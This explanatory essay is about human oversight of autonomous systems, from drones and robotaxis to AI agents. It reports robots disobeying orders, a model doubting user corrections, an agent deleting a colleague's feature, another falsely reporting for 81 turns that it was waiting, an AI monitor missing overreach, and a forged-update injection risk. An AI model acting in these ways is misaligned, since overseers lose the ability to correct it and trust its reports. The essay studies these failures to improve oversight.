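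A robot can reliably judge when to disobey an order only if its model includes the right features. Suppose the operator keeps sending the drone around a hospital because rescue helicopters land there, but the drone's model covers only picture quality and battery use. The drone treats each detour order as a mistake and takes the direct route into the helicopters' path. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, but they still did better than robots that always obeyed.

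Milli and colleagues also designed a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence about the person's preferences. A robot with the right features and a suitable estimation method almost always would. If it often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. For now, Milli and colleagues recommend designs that err on the side of obedience.

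Their model is less suited to changing priorities, because the weights never change. A drone that has learned from a hundred orders that photographs come first might treat the first order to look for survivors as a mistake. An operator therefore needs a way to tell the drone explicitly that the ranking has changed, so that it doesn't treat the order as more evidence about the old ranking. The robot in the model also can't ask whether the person meant the order, which would often be the best response to a surprising one.

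### How AI models handle updates

Models can also fail to follow an order they should accept. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how language models handle interruptions while reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. They measured how long each model reasoned without interruption, then interrupted it at points between 10% and 90% of that length. They demanded an answer, told the model to hurry or corrected the problem. For the last of these, they had altered the original problem so that a model could get the right answer only by using the correction.

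When an update came late, accuracy fell by up to 60%. About 80% of the errors after updates came from what Wu and colleagues call "self-doubt", in which the model questions the new information and returns to its original reasoning. In one problem, a correction changed a jury's lowest possible score from zero to one. A model noticed that this contradicted the original statement and kept second-guessing the correction.

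When an interruption forced them to answer immediately, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long ("reasoning leakage"). Others, when told to hurry, stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer ("panic"), which lowered accuracy by up to 30% on harder problems.

The researchers greatly reduced self-doubt by adding a few sentences after the update, written as if by the model, including one falsely stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions and helped on harder ones. But an attacker who can insert a false update can insert the same sentence, so making models less suspicious of genuine updates may also make forged ones work better. Separate software should check who sent an update before the model reads it.

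Wu and colleagues mainly tested fairly small open models, because commercial providers don't let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites, including some built on larger commercial models. They usually sent the user's updated instructions 60% of the way through the task. When the update added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. The old starting point stayed in the website's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey.

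Newer models also have trouble with changes. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding agents by saving each one's work partway through a task and continuing it twice from that point, once as planned and once with a change, such as to the code, the goal or the agent's access to a tool. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62% and 18%. When the change affected a tool or session, or made the agent's evidence out of date, no agent succeeded in both continuations of any task.

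The scoring was strict, since an agent had to pass every check. In one case, an agent removed a feature that a colleague had just added, though all 39 of the original tests still passed. In another, a cancellation arrived after the agent's action had taken effect outside the workspace. The agent compensated for that effect but failed a check on whether it had preserved other work. Both would be failures in an office, though less serious than not doing the job at all.

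*SWE-Shift* included changes that agents had to discover for themselves. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler case, in which users told web agents directly about new requirements. The five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, fully completed between 28% and 43% of the tasks, but much of the difficulty was in the tasks themselves. In 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, giving the requirements gradually instead of all at the start improved 32% of the results and worsened 28%.

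Huang and colleagues told five agents that something had changed, let them inspect the current state and removed the conversation from before the change. This combination raised the share of tasks completed both with and without the change by 6 to 9 percentage points, though it remained below 18%. Removing the old conversation was the most helpful step for most of the agents. But Zhang and colleagues, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found that removing the old conversation made almost no difference to quality. In their tests, combining all the current instructions into one rewritten statement raised the average share of requirements met from 65% to 72%, while resetting the browser lowered it to 59%. For the flood team, these results favour sending the drone a complete, updated plan with each change, while keeping the pictures it has already taken.

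Agents also need to keep earlier requirements in force. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented 77.3% of newly requested features at the first attempt, but 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed a later check. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Users Change Their Minds* that agents replacing a detail often put the new value in the wrong field. The drone would make the same mistake if it read a new height limit of forty metres as a distance limit.

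### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI developers publish rules about whose instructions take priority. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. If two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users. But Anthropic does not treat this order as a strict hierarchy and relies more on the model's judgement.

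The two companies largely agree about text that a model finds during a task. By default, instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's output are information that the model has no duty to follow. Suppose a county's AI agent is sorting email and opens a message that says to cancel the evacuation buses. Under either company's rules, the agent should tell its user about the message and not cancel the buses. This holds even if the mayor really sent the message and has authority over the buses, because the mayor has not been given authority over the agent.

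Neither company wants its models to obey every instruction, and each sets limits that users can't remove. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow the chain of command within those limits, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Milli and colleagues similarly advise erring on the side of obedience while a system's model of human preferences is incomplete.

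The companies differ more on when an agent should pause. OpenAI's rules call for an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covers the smaller goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must ask. The scope must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless someone renews its approval. Anthropic's constitution gives more weight to the drawbacks of waiting. It encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while continuing with something else or making reversible choices. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

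OpenAI's expiry rule better protects against an agent that keeps running after everyone has forgotten about it. Anthropic's approach suits a long job where most choices are easy to undo. An agent controlling the drone with the line would need parts of both, because an automatic stop when its approval expired could be as dangerous as dropping the line on purpose.

Rules of this kind describe how a company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. The rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one also doesn't help if the agent accepts a new starting point but leaves the old starting point in the form.

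### California's emergency orders to driverless cars

Driverless cars in California must respond to orders from people outside the company that operates them. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has allowed emergency officials to send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message". The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote detailed regulations to accompany the law, and NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) reported that they took effect on 1 May, two months before the date in the act.

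According to the text of the law on FindLaw (2025), a wide range of officials can use this power, including emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders. They can use it only to keep cars out of an area because of an emergency, not to choose a car's destination or change how it drives. A forged message therefore couldn't send cars into a fire, though it could leave passengers waiting on a corner.

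It is harder to establish that an instruction is authentic. Officials may use "commonly available communication methods" and identify the place by an address, an intersection or coordinates. That helps a firefighter who has no special equipment, but the manufacturer may have to verify the caller's identity within the same two minutes. Quickly calling back on a number from a list of dispatch centres would catch many hoaxes.

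The order adds a temporary restriction to the cars' existing instructions, so they can still carry passengers elsewhere. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the official decides how long the restriction lasts and can extend it. The manufacturer can't send its cars back before the restriction ends, even if the emergency seems to be over. The department changed its definition of an "avoidance area" to match the law after commenters objected that its draft went further.

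The two-minute limit applies to the manufacturer's direction to its fleet, so it doesn't guarantee that every car will be out of the area by then. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so some cars may drive in before the direction reaches them. Others may be unable to leave safely because a passenger is halfway out of the door, or because a fire hose is lying across the road and a car that obeyed the direction literally could drive over it.

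The rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose cars violate a geofencing restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended. That gives the company a strong reason to move its cars quickly, which is usually what firefighters want. But if a car is stuck behind a fire hose, the firefighters need to reach someone who can keep it still until they have cleared the road.

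## Whether people can handle the decisions passed to them

On 20 December 2025, much of San Francisco was without power, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stood at intersections waiting for a person to answer their requests for help. Supporters of mediation recommend such requests, but too few people were free to answer them. A San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold. California's emergency rules for driverless cars had not yet taken effect.

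### The San Francisco blackout

The outage began with a fire at a substation and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

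Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates its passenger service, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In this outage too, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot. It had already begun returning some at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

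Waymo also counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone retrieved it. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic.

A small share of the stops caused much of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to avoid the area. The city warned that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

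The cars had mostly judged the signals correctly, but the assumption that a human assistant would be free within seconds failed. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, according to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Each assistant answers a request, returns to a shared pool and takes the next, without watching any particular car. The cars resolve most of their questions before an answer arrives. This works well when cars have problems at different times, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem at once.

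Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The timing supports this, since nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., when cars were still in the way. But the software can't be fully separated from the management, because it included the rule that made cars wait for confirmation.

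Waymo previously had an assistant mediate each doubtful crossing. Now a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. This revises one assumption for every car in the region, so the cars need fewer confirmations.

### How quickly a backlog grows

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road. Each sends an average of 0.2 requests an hour, and an operator takes 30 seconds to answer one. Ten operators can answer 1,200 requests an hour but receive only 200, so they are busy about 17% of the time. A manager might reasonably think ten is too many.

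Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car sends six requests an hour. The operators now receive 6,000 requests an hour but can still answer only 1,200, so the backlog at first grows by 4,800 an hour. The growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests. About 500 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the number levels off at about 800, when the other 200 send 1,200 requests an hour, as many as the operators can answer.

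Hiring more operators helps less than one might expect:

| Operators | Cars waiting once the backlog levels off | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 400 | 7 minutes |
| 40 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |

The company would need 50 operators to keep up with 6,000 requests an hour, and all of them would be busy all the time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain found that naval personnel redirecting simulated missiles in flight performed worse when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard the company would need 72 operators, more than seven times its usual staff.

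The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who took requests in order of arrival might clear a car to move while another still blocked it.

Outsiders can't make this calculation for a real fleet. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often remote assistants intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

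### What regulators have done since

No California regulator appears to have published findings on why the cars stopped. The CPUC questioned Waymo in January 2026, but Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision in the same proceeding, covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports and has no section on the blackout. CPUC staff approved a larger service area on 14 August in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), after asking Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in a protest, but staff ruled it out of scope, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads.

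The California DMV adopted new rules in April. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes standards for remote staff and a power to limit the size of a company's fleet. The department began work on the rules in 2024, so the blackout didn't prompt them.

California now requires companies to report when their autonomous cars get stuck, including whether several got stuck at once. The DMV had previously learned of such cases only from the news and social media, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But the requirement applies only when a car is stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. It would not cover the more than 96% of Waymo's long stops on 20 December that ended with the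 car driving on, even if the car had blocked an intersection for half an hour.

Waymo's cars have since caused jams for other reasons. On 4 July 2026 they contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 people. The mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). Later that month a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). On 18 November Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

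Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped with a crowd or a flood. Waymo can add a response for each kind of event after it happens, but a new kind can still cause every car to pass decisions to the same few people.

### How often to prompt an operator

Frequent requests can make the results worse even when one person supervises only a few vehicles. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Participants supervised a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. The vehicles divided the work among themselves, and software prompted the participant to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

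Rapid replanning increased participants' workload and lowered the whole team's performance. Participants did worst when they ignored the software's timing and kept imposing their own new plans. People who played video games tended to cooperate better with the software and got better results.

One remedy is to let operators choose how often the software prompts them. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tried this in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Most participants changed the rate, and they kept their workload moderate. But the starting rate influenced the rates they chose for the rest of the session, so a designer who sets the default partly determines how often operators are prompted. Participants who started with more frequent prompts got worse results.

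Both experiments used simulations, and the prompts offered better plans rather than warnings about danger. The results support sending fewer prompts about small improvements, but they don't show that a drone should wait two minutes before reporting people under its flight path.

### Wrong answers and too much trust

A quick answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. Waymo told Markey the following month that its cars can reject unsafe suggestions, but this one acted on the wrong answer after correctly stopping.

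In other cases the machine makes the mistake and people fail to correct it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to a January 2005 summary report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had been set up for heavy missile attacks, when there is little time to think. It therefore ran largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software.

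The situation in Iraq was very different. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, one of them might observe a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, so the Board concluded that even a very unlikely error could lead to a shootdown. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where a good monitor raises mostly false alarms because real failures are rare.

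The Board also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor sharing of information between air-defence units. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software had classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general threats and included little on identifying false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace.

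The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything they knew came from the system that had made the mistake. Their training had also fixed their assumption about which threats to expect. More human control would have helped only if the crew had also had more time or another source of information.

### Supervising AI agents

People who use AI agents face a similar choice between approving each action and watching for trouble. Anthropic compared new and experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026). New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

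This suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. It doesn't show that they supervise better, because the study didn't establish how many serious mistakes they caught or missed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions.

Asking users to approve each action may offer little protection. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. That could be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless, but the rate alone doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a careful user could approve 93 and still refuse the dangerous one, while a user who refused seven at random would have only a 7% chance of stopping it.

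Anthropic responded by having another AI model screen the actions, so that people receive fewer requests. The model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of those actions a person would have stopped after approving dozens of harmless ones.

An agent may also fail without asking its supervisor for anything, so a supervisor who only answers requests would have no chance to step in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

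The same study used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run, long before its effects were visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the study included only failures, it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover. It suggests that a supervisor should look for contradictions early in the record, and that one who reads only the agent's latest message would often find the error too late.

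### The strike on a school in Minab

Outdated information can also go uncorrected when people make the final decision. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

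Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

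If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, requiring a person's approval was not enough. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Seven people working around the clock could give each target ten minutes, so speed alone need not rule out a careful review. But a reviewer who checks only the old record that the software used will probably reach the same conclusion. To catch the error, the reviewer needs a recent picture or a warning from someone who knows the place, and enough authority to stop the strike. The legal duty to cancel an attack is also of little use if the information that would trigger it never reaches someone with that authority.

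### Making the decisions manageable

One remedy is to ask people less often, and the best evidence for it comes from the experiments on replanning. Combining requests can do this without leaving questions unanswered. In the example of 1,000 cars, suppose the 6,000 requests an hour concern 200 dark intersections. If one answer per intersection is valid for an hour, the operators receive 200 requests an hour, as on a normal day, and are again busy 17% of the time.

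The disadvantage is that a wrong answer now affects about 30 crossings instead of one. The company should therefore combine only questions that have the same answer for every car, such as whether a signal has power, and not questions like whether a child is stepping off the kerb. Waymo reports that marking a blacked-out region reduces requests but hasn't published by how much.

Sharing context can help people as well as machines. The Patriot crews needed information from other units, and a person reviewing a target needs to know how old the intelligence is. Investigators have identified missing information as a cause of bad decisions. That is a good reason to supply it, but a test in which better information led to better decisions would be stronger evidence. More information also takes longer to read. If extra pictures raised the time per request from 30 to 60 seconds, ten operators could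 answer 600 requests an hour instead of 1,200.

The number of staff needed for a surge is easy to calculate, but little published research tests surge staffing. Missy Cummings, who worked on the replanning experiments, has called for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Cummings and Koopman both want extra permit requirements for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Few companies would keep seven times their usual staff on standby for a blackout, so limiting the number of cars may be more practical.

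Staff can also put urgent requests first. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo told city supervisors at a hearing in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline. Waymo said it had since created a system for setting priorities. Ten operators who each take 30 seconds per request finish one every three seconds on average. If a request about a blocked ambulance goes to the front of the queue, an operator can handle it almost at once, even with 800 cars waiting.

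The remaining remedy is to give the system a safe default while it waits for a person to reply. Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection, but during the blackout some stayed at intersections while they waited for an answer. A system therefore needs to limit how long it waits for a reply, as well as check its connection. Smith argues that a car should either keep moving safely or reach a stable, low-risk state while it waits for help. No published trial compares such defaults, but the case for them is strong because they don't depend on how many people are on duty. However, they require enough space, and 800 cars can't all pull over on the same few streets.

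A drone can't wait as long for an answer. Suppose one operator supervises the county's twenty drones, and all of them report a possible crowd at once. Each drone can wait five minutes before it must fly back. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the operator can answer ten drones before the other ten have to leave. If several drones are looking at the same riverbank, one answer could cover them all, provided the operator has compared more than one of their pictures.
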